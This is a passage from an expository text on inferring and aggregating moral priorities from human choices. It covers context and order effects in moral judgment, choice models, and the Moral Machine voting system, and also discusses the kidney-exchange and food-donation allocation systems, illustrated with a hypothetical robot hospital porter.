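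Some of the variation between dilemmas may come from people who don't see the decoy as a decoy. In one dilemma, a sheriff must release a prisoner from an overcrowded jail. Hao and Lewis assumed that robbing a child to help one's own sick child is more excusable than doing so to help a sick parent. For anyone who thinks the opposite, the intended decoy is the better option. When Hao and Lewis simulated choosers with rankings taken from real people, the simulation reproduced part of the variation.

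Other evidence on moral decoys is thin. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and lay people for five biases. Their decoy had a significant effect in either group only by a lenient one-sided test. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (2020) found that adding irrelevant options raised people's ratings of pushing a heavy person to his death to save others. Philosophers were no less susceptible than lay people.

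None of these experiments tested the compromise or similarity effect, and none observed real decisions. Hao and Lewis also mention that the attraction effect often disappears in consumer research when the options are described without numbers. A porter in a corridor sees patients rather than a table of figures, so the effect might be weaker there than in a questionnaire.

### Order and wording

The evidence on presentation is stronger. If an interviewer asks the porter whether he may ring a bell to make patients step aside, he may judge it more harshly just after a question about shoving a patient out of the way with the trolley. That would be an order effect. It would be a wording effect if his answer depended on whether the interviewer called the blood "four minutes late" or "there within half an hour", when both were true.

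Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They used pairs of cases such as Push, in which someone stops a runaway vehicle by pushing a person in front of it, and Switch, in which someone diverts it onto a track where it kills one person instead of five. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that 54% of the philosophers who saw the Switch type first rated the two cases as equally good or bad, compared with 73% of those who saw the Push type first.

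Perhaps those philosophers had answered carelessly or had no settled view. To find out, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, 2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

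| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Ratings of Switch changed the most with the order of the cases. People who had just condemned Push or Drop tended to give Switch a similar rating, so 45% rated Push and Switch equally when Push came first, compared with only 24% when Switch came first. This may partly be because people try to keep their own answers consistent, which leads those who saw the cases in different orders to contradict each other.

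Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect didn't shrink. It also wasn't smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases or said they already had a stable opinion. Among ethics specialists, the share of equal ratings was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

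Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. A safe programme saves 200, and a risky one has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. When the description gave the number of deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme in the first scenario they saw. When it gave the number of people saved, 32% did. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

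One defence is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme better than it sounds. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have the same effect in every scenario. But when participants went on to a second scenario with the opposite wording, their answers moved towards the ones people gave to the first wording.

These experiments compared groups, so they don't show how many individuals would have answered differently. But a survey that always asks its questions in the same order and wording could produce very consistent answers that would change if the order or wording did.

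### Models that take the options into account

In 1972, Tversky proposed a model of the similarity effect called elimination by aspects. In this model, a person picks one feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. The person repeats this until one option is left.

Suppose "quick" comes up first with probability 0.6 and "few patients" with probability 0.4. When only the main and back corridors are open, the porter takes the main one 60% of the time. If the hospital opens the parallel corridor, "quick" still comes up first 60% of the time, but two corridors now satisfy it, so he takes each of them 30% of the time and the back corridor 40%. An observer who counts only routes will see his favourite change from the main corridor to the back one, even though he follows each norm as often as before. Recording which norm he followed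 as well as which route he took removes this particular contradiction.

When each feature is a norm that a route either satisfies or violates, Tversky's model amounts to drawing a new order of norms from a Plackett–Luce distribution on each run. This is why it can't explain the attraction effect. Any order that makes a route the best of three also makes it better than each of the other two, so adding a third route can reduce but never increase how often each original route is chosen.

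Bower and Balzano (2020) let the comparison itself determine which features count. In one version of their model, people compare two options only on the features where the two differ most. Imagine three routes with these violations, and a porter who gives all three norms equal weight:

| Route | D | Y | Q (keep quiet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| East | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| South | 1 | 3 | 0 |

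North and East differ most on D, where North is better. East and South differ most on Y, where East is better. South and North differ most on Q, where South is better. If the porter attends only to the largest difference, he will usually choose North over East, East over South, and South over North, though his weights never change. Adding up all the violations gives 6 for North, 5 for East and 4 for South, so a robot with the same weights and no limit on its attention would always go South.

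Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) deal with larger sets. In their model, every option on offer can raise or lower the appeal of every other. If $u_{xz}$ is the effect of $z$ on the appeal of $x$, then

$$P(x\mid S)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z\in S,\,z\neq x}u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y\in S}\exp\left(\sum_{z\in S,\,z\neq y}u_{yz}\right)}$$

For the porter with the basement, the model attributes the odds of 1.5 to the two corridors' effects on each other and the rest to the basement, which roughly doubles the odds of the back corridor against the main one. The ordinary model is the special case without context effects, so an analyst can test whether the extra terms improve the fit.

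Ten routes already require 90 such terms, so Seshadri and colleagues also offer a version that describes each option with a few hidden features. The records must also include many different sets of routes. The model can't determine which set reveals the porter's real priorities, so the analyst has to choose a baseline. The choices between two corridors are a sensible one.

### Can a decoy be useful information?

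Hao and Lewis warn against treating the attraction effect as irrational. They favour Howes and colleagues' 2016 explanation. People can't work out exactly how good an option is, so they combine a rough estimate of its overall value with simple comparisons, such as "this plan saves more people than that one". These comparisons are also unreliable, but they add information.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the porter has no idea how good any route is overall, so each route's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. He notices that the back corridor is better than the basement on both norms. He should therefore expect the back corridor's value to be 2/3, the average for the better of two such routes. The main corridor is better than each of the others on one norm and worse on the other, so he learns little about it from the comparison and should still expect about 1/2. Choosing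 the back corridor is therefore reasonable. If he had already known each route's exact value, he would have learned nothing from the comparison with the basement.

As evidence, Hao and Lewis cite an experiment with money gambles, in which students who reversed more often with the decoys also chose gambles with higher average winnings. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because picking decoys lowered both a student's average winnings and how often they reversed. The two main gambles had almost the same average winnings, so a student's average depended mostly on how rarely they picked the decoy, and a pair of answers that included the decoy couldn't count as a reversal. The rescue plans showed no such link, perhaps because nearly everyone scored close to the maximum.

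Even if the explanation is right, a robot shouldn't copy the effect. The porter relies on the basement because he is unsure about the corridors, but a robot that can count the patients and time the routes doesn't have that uncertainty. It needs to learn from him how much a minute matters compared with a patient.

But deleting the reversals from the data would be a mistake. People whose answers change with the decoy probably value the two options almost equally, so their reversals contain information about the weights. Keeping only the people who answered consistently would make priorities look stronger than they are. It is better to keep every choice along with the full list of options, fit a model that includes the effect of the list, and ask some of the questions with a decoy that favors the other option.

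### When the circumstances should matter

A porter who waits for patients on routine deliveries and pushes through in emergencies isn't contradicting himself. His priority structure contains a condition. One way to represent this is to let the weights depend on the circumstances, with $c=1$ in an emergency and $c=0$ otherwise:

$$w_D(c)-w_Y(c)=-0.4+0.8\,c$$

Y outweighs D by 0.4 on routine deliveries, and D outweighs Y by 0.4 in emergencies. If one delivery in five is an emergency, the porter will put D first 20% of the time, and a system that ignores $c$ may conclude that he puts Y first but sometimes makes mistakes. A robot that learned this order would wait in every emergency, so all its errors would occur where a delay does the most harm.

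Sometimes the condition becomes unnecessary when the system measures violations better. A minute's delay may harm a bleeding patient far more than it harms someone awaiting a routine operation. If the system measures delay by the harm it causes instead of in minutes, one fixed pair of weights may explain both choices. In other cases the weights do seem to change. In the war study by Guzmán and colleagues, the average weight on civilian lives was lower when the civilians supported the war, although the number of lives at stake was the same.

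Considering too many conditions can also make a mere slip look like an exception. If an observer notes twenty yes-or-no details about each delivery, there are more than a million possible combinations, so nearly every delivery will be unique. The observer could then explain any slip with a rule such as "he pushes through on wet Tuesdays when the lift is out of order". The system should add an exception to the priority structure only if it also predicts the person's behavior on deliveries that the system didn't use to find it.

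### When a later norm replaces an earlier one

A change of mind is easiest to recognise when people announce it. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* presents a system that keeps track of what a person has permitted and forbidden. Its running example is Karli, who keeps revising her instructions about her medical information:

| Earlier statement | Later statement | What the system concludes |
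|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records. | You may tell my husband what prescriptions I take. | It may tell her husband about prescriptions and share nothing else. |
| You must share my health conditions with my children. | Do not share my medical records. | It may not tell even the children. |
| Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I take. | You may share my medical records. | It may share everything except prescriptions with her husband. |

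The system treats an obligation as a permission, because its norms only restrict plans and never prompt it to act. A later permission overrides a prohibition if it covers no more than the prohibition does. Otherwise, the prohibition applies. So if Karli permits the system to share her records and tells it not to upset her husband, it may share them only when that wouldn't upset him, whichever she said first.

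Two of the old legal maxims, that a later norm overrides an earlier one and that a specific norm overrides a general one, give opposite answers in the last two rows. The system follows the later norm for the children and the more specific one for the husband. Both choices protect her privacy, which is appropriate for medical records but may not be in a hospital corridor.

Suppose a hospital tells its robot porter to deliver urgent supplies on time and never to make patients step aside. Neither norm covers everything the other does, so the prohibition takes priority and the robot waits, however urgent the delivery. The hospital can then create an exception by adding that the robot may make patients step aside when it carries blood. But if a manager later repeats the general prohibition, the exception disappears, even if the manager only meant it as a reminder.

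The system answered all 1,536 test dialogues correctly. The dialogues were artificial and all concerned whether to reveal someone's likes and dislikes, and the paper's authors supplied the correct answers. The result therefore confirms that the program applies its rules but doesn't show that people intend their statements this way. The system also follows only one person's norms at a time and can't weigh them against another person's norms.

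Demonstrators rarely announce a change of mind, so an observer usually has to infer it from the dates of their choices. Suppose a porter has put Y first ten times and D first ten times. If the order of these choices were random, the chance that all ten of one kind would come before all ten of the other would be about 1 in 92,000. A single clean switch is strong evidence of a lasting change, and the system should rely on the later choices. If the two kinds of choice alternate irregularly, random wavering is a better explanation.

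Even when someone's choices switch cleanly, we have to check whether their circumstances changed at the same time. A porter may have begun to put D first on the day he moved to the emergency department, and he might go back to his old choices if he returned to his old ward.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An observer can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time and then changing it back:

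| Explanation | Change only the presentation or the unused options | Change only the relevant facts | Restore everything at a later date | Does the porter defend the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context effect | His choice switches | No switch | The old choice returns | No |
| Conditional priority | No switch | His choice switches | The old choice returns | Yes |
| Change of mind | No switch | No switch | The new choice remains | He rejects his earlier choice |

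Because choices are partly random, the observer must repeat each condition several times and look for a change in how often the person chooses each option. The causes can also occur together. For example, a porter may have changed his mind about emergencies and also be sensitive to decoys.

An observer can't tell a decoy from an emergency by behaviour alone, because both make the porter switch and then switch back. The observer also has to judge whether the change in the situation is a good reason to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman rely on such a judgment when they define a biasing factor as one they assume philosophers wouldn't endorse on reflection. An observer could ask the porter whether the opening of the basement should affect his choice between the two corridors. Asking him to think harder about the delivery itself may not help, since the philosophers who had to stop and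 reflect were just as sensitive to order and wording.

The timing of the question may matter too. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push accepted the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. They may have adjusted the principle to fit the judgments they had just made. The 2015 study didn't find this order effect, so the evidence is mixed. Still, it would be safer to ask the porter, on a different day from the deliveries, what ought to matter, so that he isn't defending something he has just done.

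### Two porters who only seem to disagree

Ines and Omar have the same priorities. Both put Y first on routine deliveries and D first in emergencies, and neither ever makes a mistake. Ines works nights in the emergency department, while Omar works days on the general wards.

| Porter | Emergencies | Routine deliveries | Share of deliveries with D first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80 | 20 | 80% |
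| Omar | 10 | 90 | 10% |

If the hospital compares only the totals, Ines seems to care about punctuality and Omar about patients. A learning system might assign them to different types and ask them to vote on a conflict they already agree about. Once it separates emergencies from routine deliveries, the apparent disagreement disappears. A context effect could mislead the system in the same way if Omar's building had a basement route and Ines's didn't.

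Circumstances can also hide a real disagreement. A third porter, Lena, puts D first on every delivery. If the hospital observes both her and Ines only in emergencies, their records will be identical, and the difference will appear only when a robot has to make a routine delivery.

Separating emergency from routine deliveries works for Ines and Omar because each of them handled some of both. If Ines had handled only emergencies and Omar only routine deliveries, the hospital could not tell whether they agreed, however many more records of the same sort it collected. It would have to swap their shifts for a while, or at least ask each of them about the other's deliveries.

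## How were Moral Machine answers turned into one voted rule?

Suppose the hospital has swapped the porters' shifts, compared the porters under similar conditions, and found that they still disagree. A robot porter can't follow a hundred priority orders at once, so someone has to merge them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to merge moral priorities on a large scale. It used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website to build a system that chooses between fatal car accidents on the visitors' behalf.

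They argue that because ethicists have debated moral principles for centuries without agreeing, a machine that needs an answer can fall back on people's opinions. They intend the system only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way of avoiding and that the law doesn't settle. The system collects people's answers, fits a model to each person, averages the models, and uses the average to choose an option when a dilemma comes up.

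### The answers

Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one of two groups, and the visitor chooses which. Each session has 13 such dilemmas. In some, the groups differ in one obvious respect, such as age, gender or fitness, and in others the website fills both groups at random. Nearly all the dilemmas are norm conflicts. For instance, sparing the larger group may mean killing pedestrians who had a green light.

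The system describes each option with 23 numbers. Twenty count characters of different types, including men, pregnant women, female doctors, male athletes and dogs. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another records whether they are crossing legally, illegally or neither. The last is the total number of characters.

### A model for each visitor

Each visitor $i$ gets a vector $w_i$ with one weight per feature. The value of an option is the weighted sum of its features, $w_i\cdot x$, plus normally distributed noise with variance ½. This is Thurstone's value-noise model, and with that variance it becomes

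$$P_i(x\text{ over }z)=\Phi\big(w_i\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

Suppose a visitor's weights are −0.8 for each man killed, −0.9 for each woman killed and +0.4 if the victims are crossing on red. Killing a man who crosses on red then has a value of −0.4, and killing a woman in the car has a value of −0.9. The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts this visitor will choose to kill the man 69% of the time.

To find the weights, Noothigattu and colleagues maximize the likelihood of the visitor's answers. If the visitor chose $X_j$ over $Z_j$ in dilemma $j$, the log-likelihood is

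$$\mathcal L(w_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\Phi\big(w_i\cdot(X_j-Z_j)\big)$$

This function is concave, so it has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck. A computer can therefore fit more than a million such models.

### Averaging the models

A car with failed brakes has no time to consult 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore replace them in advance with one summary model, whose vector is the plain average:

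$$\bar w=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i$$

Ideally, they wanted the summary model to reproduce the share of voters behind each possible ranking of the options. They found no straightforward way to compute the vector that does this best, so they matched people's average utility instead. For any option $x$, the average of $N$ independent utilities has mean $\bar w\cdot x$ and variance $1/(2N)$. The relative entropy between this average and the utility in a summary model with vector $w$ is

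$$\text{constant}+(\bar w\cdot x-w\cdot x)^2$$

It is smallest when $w=\bar w$ for every option. This result is exact, but it is about average utility, not votes. It also puts everyone's utilities on a common scale, so one person's strong preference can offset several weak ones.

When a dilemma comes up, the system computes $\bar w\cdot x$ for each option and takes the highest.

### Why the voting rule stops mattering

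This last step seems to involve no vote. Noothigattu and colleagues' main theorem is that holding a vote over the summary model would make no difference. The summary model gives every ranking of the options a probability, and they treat these probabilities as shares of an electorate, so one could apply any of the usual voting rules. Plurality picks the option with the most first places. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. Copeland's rule picks the option that beats the most others by majority. In ordinary elections, these rules often pick different winners.

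The theorem covers every rule that meets three conditions:

- It is anonymous: it ignores who cast which vote.
- It is neutral: it treats all options alike.
- It is monotonic: moving an option up in some rankings never hurts that option.

All such rules accept the option with the highest average value, at least as a joint winner.

The proof relies on a relation called swap-dominance. Option $a$ swap-dominates option $b$ if every ranking with $a$ above $b$ has at least as much support as the same ranking with the two exchanged. In the summary model, this holds whenever $a$ has the higher mean value $\mu$. Take any two utilities, a high one $u_1$ and a low one $u_2$. The chance that $a$ draws the high one and $b$ the low one, divided by the chance of the reverse, is

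$$e^{2(u_1-u_2)(\mu_a-\mu_b)}\ge1$$

Suppose that a monotonic and neutral rule accepted $b$ but rejected $a$. Take each ranking with $a$ above $b$ that has more support than its mirror image, and exchange $a$ and $b$ in the surplus votes. This only raises $b$ and lowers $a$, so by monotonicity the rule must still accept $b$ and reject $a$. But every ranking now has the support that its mirror image had before, so the election is the original one with the names $a$ and $b$ exchanged, and by neutrality the rule must accept $a$. This is a contradiction, so no monotonic and neutral rule can accept $b$ while rejecting $a$. The option with the highest value swap-dominates all the others, and every rule has to accept at least one option, so every monotonic and neutral rule accepts the option with the highest value.

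Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that with the Borda count or Copeland's rule, choices from the summary model are stable, meaning that the winner still wins if some of the other options are removed. With a real electorate, the winner can change. In one of their examples, half the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W and half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. X wins the Borda count by 6 points to 5 for Y (counting one voter from each half). If U and V are removed and the voters still rank the other options in the same order, Y beats X by 3 to 2.

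### What happens to the porters' cycle

The theorem applies to the summary model, not to the people it summarizes. The model scores every option on one scale, so its majorities can't form a cycle. The example of the hundred porters shows what using a single scale hides.

Suppose the options are to keep norm D (deliver on time), Y (yield to patients) or Q (keep quiet), and each porter's fitted model scores keeping his highest norm 2, his middle norm 1 and his lowest 0. The average scores are 1.05 for D, 1.10 for Y and 0.85 for Q, so the summary model ranks them Y, D, Q. A single set of weights fitted to all the porters gave the same order.

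| Conflict | Porters' own orders | Average over the 100 fitted models | Summary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D put above Y | 65% | 55% | 48% |
| Y put above Q | 75% | 64% | 60% |
| Q put above D | 60% | 51% | 42% |

The fitted models still contain the cycle, though noise weakens it. Averaging the vectors then removes it, without anyone having decided which of the three majorities to overrule or learned that there was a decision to make.

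The voting rules also give different results for the porters themselves. D wins under plurality with 40 first places, Y wins the Borda count with 110 points to 105 for D and 85 for Q, and Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. No norm swap-dominates another. Between D and Y, for example, 40 porters hold the order D, Y, Q and none holds Y, D, Q, but 35 hold Y, Q, D and none holds D, Q, Y. Once the average replaces the porters, all these rules accept Y.

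Some of the same researchers later made this point about their own system. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call the choice of voting rule a "nonissue" under that implementation because of the structure of the summary model, and add that summarizing may significantly reduce accuracy. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) addresses a related concern about how such voting affects minorities.

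### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the system on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. Each voter had ten weights, drawn around a common average. In each test case, the right answer was the Borda winner among five options when the voters ranked them according to their true weights.

The learning step was tested by fitting models to the noisy choices of 20 simulated voters and checking whether those models produced the same winner as the voters' true weights.

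| Setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These figures measure how often the system picks the right winner for the group, not how well it predicts one person's choices. Errors in the models of different people partly cancel out, which is presumably why the results are better with 40 voters than with 20.

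They tested the averaging step separately, using the true weights. With enough voters, the summary model picked the right winner 93.9% of the time. This simulation is a fairly easy test of averaging, because the voters' weights cluster around one average. Voters in several distinct camps, like the porters, would be a harder test.

The real data had no true weights to compare with, so Noothigattu and colleagues checked only the averaging step. For 3,000 test dilemmas, they repeatedly drew a visitor at random and then a ranking from that visitor's fitted model, and applied the Borda count to the rankings. The summary model picked the same winner as this vote in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

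So both sides of the comparison used fitted models in place of the visitors themselves. If the models misrepresent the visitors, the summary can match the models perfectly and still be wrong about the visitors. A direct test would hold back some of each visitor's answers and count how often the chosen outcome matches what most visitors picked.

The test also used only the Borda count, which favours the summary model. In the porter example, where each porter's values are evenly spaced, averaging gives the same result as the Borda count, while plurality picks a different norm. With only two options, the Borda count, plurality and Copeland's rule are all simple majority votes, so the 98.2% applies to all three. The 95.1% for ten options doesn't measure how often the summary model would match plurality or Copeland's rule.

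### Fourteen answers for twenty-three weights

The average visitor gave 14 answers, and the model has 23 weights for each visitor. One of the weights is redundant, because the total number of characters is the sum of the counts for the twenty character types. If a visitor's weights for all the character types go up by 0.1 and the weight for the total goes down by 0.1, every prediction stays the same. This redundancy doesn't harm the system's choices, but it makes the separate weights hard to interpret.

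The other 22 are a bigger problem. Some set of weights will fit all 14 answers perfectly, whatever they are, unless the differences between the groups in one dilemma happen to be a combination of those in others. Even a visitor who answered at random would therefore appear to have firm priorities.

A perfect fit also has no best length. Suppose a vector gives the chosen option a lead of 1 in each of the 14 dilemmas. Doubling or tripling the vector makes the same answers more probable:

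| Lead of the chosen option | Probability of one answer | Probability of all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 9% |
| 2 | 98% | 72% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% |

The likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so no finite weights maximize it. The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty on large weights. Noothigattu and colleagues mention neither a penalty nor any rescaling of the vectors before averaging them. The fitted vectors are still finite because the computer stops its search at some point, but without a penalty their lengths depend partly on where it stops. The software may have limited the lengths in a way the paper doesn't describe.

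A person with a longer vector has more influence on the average. For example, ten porters might face the same conflict between D and Y. Nine of them put D first 60% of the time, and the tenth puts Y first 99% of the time. In Thurstone's model, each of the nine has a lead of 0.253 for D, for a total of 2.28, while the tenth has a lead of 2.33 for Y. The average therefore slightly favours Y, although the ten porters together put D first 54% of the time. If the tenth porter had put Y first every time, his fitted lead would be unlimited, and he could outvote any number of colleagues who sometimes vary.

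Whether this is unfair depends on why the nine porters' answers vary. If they are nearly indifferent, they lose little when the tenth gets his way, and a strong preference arguably should count for more. If they care just as much but slip more often, the average gives the tenth more weight only because he clicks more carefully. We can't tell these two cases apart from the length of a vector, for the same reason that we couldn't determine both the Boltzmann $\beta$ and a porter's weights from his ten runs.

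Scaling all vectors to the same length would stop consistent people from dominating, but it would also give someone who answers by coin toss as much influence as someone with clear priorities. Another remedy is to use everyone's answers when fitting each person's model. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for truly accurate models, and they cite later work that does this by assuming everybody's weights come from a common distribution. That method predicted visitors' answers better.

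The 98.2% agreement is some evidence that a few very long vectors did not dominate the average. The test drew every visitor with the same probability, so if they had, the summary model should have disagreed with the Borda count more often. The simulations give more reason to doubt the individual models. With 20 features and 30 answers per voter, the group's winner was right only 74.6% of the time, and Moral Machine visitors gave about half as many answers about slightly more features. But there were 1.3 million visitors instead of 20 voters, so random errors could cancel out far more.

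### Objections to the dilemmas

One objection that Noothigattu and colleagues raise themselves is that visitors to a website may be poorly informed or answer in a hurry. They reply that much of this noise should cancel out when the system combines the models. That is plausible for slips, which go in different directions, but it doesn't work for errors that many visitors share, such as a reaction to how the website presents the dilemmas.

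They also ask whether a car should consider gender and profession when it chooses who dies. Yet the features leave out much that seems to matter, because each group either lives or dies, with no probabilities or lesser injuries. They reply that choosing features will be a problem for any approach based on machine learning, and that at least some of the system's limitations belong to this first version and not to the method. They hope to add ethical and legal principles over time and fall back on the voted choice where those principles give no answer.

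*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using the dilemmas as a benchmark for whether a machine behaves ethically. It cites Edmond Awad, who worked on both the experiment and the voting system, as saying that the experiment was originally supposed to be purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose, saying their work began when they realized that data collected to understand people could also be used to automate decisions. A system that acts on people's preferences can be wrong about what they ought to prefer, which isn't a risk for a study that only describes those preferences.

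### Kidneys: a pooled model and no vote

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) chose features by asking people first. A kidney exchange arranges swaps among patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor, so that one patient's donor gives to another patient. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the algorithm needs a way to choose among them.

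The researchers asked 100 people which facts about patients the allocation of kidneys ought and ought not to consider. Age came out on top, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given age as an example. Next came health-related behaviour (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs. Freedman and colleagues fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 answers:

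| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
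| 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

This system fits one model to the pooled answers of the 289 people, with no individual models and no vote. Pooling hides any cycle in the group's preferences, just as averaging does. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), addresses the differences between people.

Noothigattu and colleagues criticize the system for using these scores as if they measured benefit to society. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient's transplant is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues share the concern, since their scores, taken literally, would make one transplant for the first patient in the table worth more than four for the second. They avoid the worst consequences by using the scores only to break ties. The number of transplants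 comes before the scores in a lexicographic order, so no preference for a type of patient can reduce how many people get a kidney.

They also replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, falling in even steps from 1 to 0.993. The two sets can break a tie differently. Together, the first and last patients in the table score higher than two patients of the second type on the original scores (1.003 to 0.472) but lower on the nearly equal ones (1.993 to 1.998). In simulations of five years of matching, however, each type of patient was matched about as often with one set as with the other, so the order of the patients mattered much more there than the exact weights.

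The order had a large effect on who got a kidney. The algorithm matched about 62% of pairs with or without the order, but using it meant the top type found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They say a real exchange would need medical experts, patients and other stakeholders to take part.

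### Food donations: a vote without a summary model

A system for distributing food did involve the people concerned. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors and decides which charity should receive it. Its staff made these decisions by hand, often choosing what was convenient, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends recipients based on the views of staff, charities, volunteer drivers and donors. Sending food to the neediest charity may mean a longer drive for the volunteers than sending it to the nearest one.

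The researchers fitted the same kind of Thurstone model as in the Moral Machine system, but with far more data per person. Each of the 23 participants first compared 40 to 50 pairs of charities that differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and time since the last donation. Thirteen later answered another 50 to 100 questions. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. The 15 who completed the study then saw both models and the cases where the two disagreed, and chose one to represent them. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

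For the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of new answers (range 56% to 94%), and the written rules averaged 78%. People didn't always prefer the more accurate model. One charity director's learned model was right 90% of the time and his own rules only 76%, but he chose the rules because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case answers. A volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large charities and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing her rules that size shouldn't matter. A model fitted only to her first answers would have treated this inconsistency as noise or learned a preference she rejects.

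For each donation, the food system has every participant's model rank all the charities, then merges the rankings by Borda count, without building a summary model. The length of a person's vector doesn't change their ranking, so it gives them no extra influence. Influence depends on role instead. On average, participants chose to give 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. Each of the three staff members thus has about 15 votes out of 100. A staff member sees the top twelve charities and makes the final choice. On records of past donations, the system's recommendations spread food more equitably than the staff had, without longer drives.

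*The Right to AI* (2025) cites this project as evidence that participation can align an algorithm with local values, but warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing.

### Which rule copes with wrong predictions?

Without a summary model, the choice of voting rule matters again. Kahng and colleagues, who worked on the food system, looked for a rule that gives the same result on imperfect predictions as on people's true rankings. They assumed that each person's predicted ranking follows a Mallows distribution around that person's own true ranking.

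Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count is robust to such errors. If one option leads another by a large enough margin in the true count, the probability that the predictions reverse them shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. Copeland's rule lacks this guarantee, as does any other rule that always follows the majority preferences between pairs of options when those preferences form a consistent order. They construct an election with clear margins in which any such rule is likely to reverse at least one pair of options.

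The guarantee requires errors to be independent between people. If all the models share a flaw, such as a missing feature, adding voters won't help. The Borda count also lacks the summary model's stability. Removing a charity from the list can change which of the others comes first, as in the example with five options.

### Counting comparisons without modelling people

Recent work on language models revisits these methods because developers train them on many people's comparisons of possible answers. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) describes this training as a kind of social choice in which the data cover only a sample of people and a sample of issues.

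*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a way around the shortage of answers per person. Instead of fitting anyone's weights, one can pool all the comparisons and calculate how often each option wins:

$$\text{normalized Borda score of }x=\frac{\text{comparisons that }x\text{ won}}{\text{comparisons that included }x}$$

The error of this score shrinks as more people take part, even if each person compares only a few pairs, so having only fourteen answers per person would not be a problem. But the method needs a fixed list of recurring options, and a car may meet a combination of victims that nobody has judged. Covering new cases requires a model of how the features count, like the one Noothigattu and colleagues built.

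*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) asks how much welfare a voting rule can lose when people choose at random according to a Plackett–Luce model. Its measure, distortion, compares the average utility of the best option with that of the winner in the worst possible case. For both the Borda count and Copeland's rule, the ratio is at most

$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

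where $\beta$ again measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. The bound is about 2.2 at $\beta=1$ and 5.1 at $\beta=5$, so the guarantee is weaker when people choose more consistently. If everyone always chose their favourite, a slight preference would look the same as a strong one.

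## How can people be grouped by the priorities they hold?

Pooling comparisons and averaging vectors both treat a divided group as one typical person. Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this, but people rarely give enough answers for it. As a compromise, a mixture model assumes that people belong to a few types, each with its own priority structure, and uses everyone's answers to estimate the types and the share of people in each.

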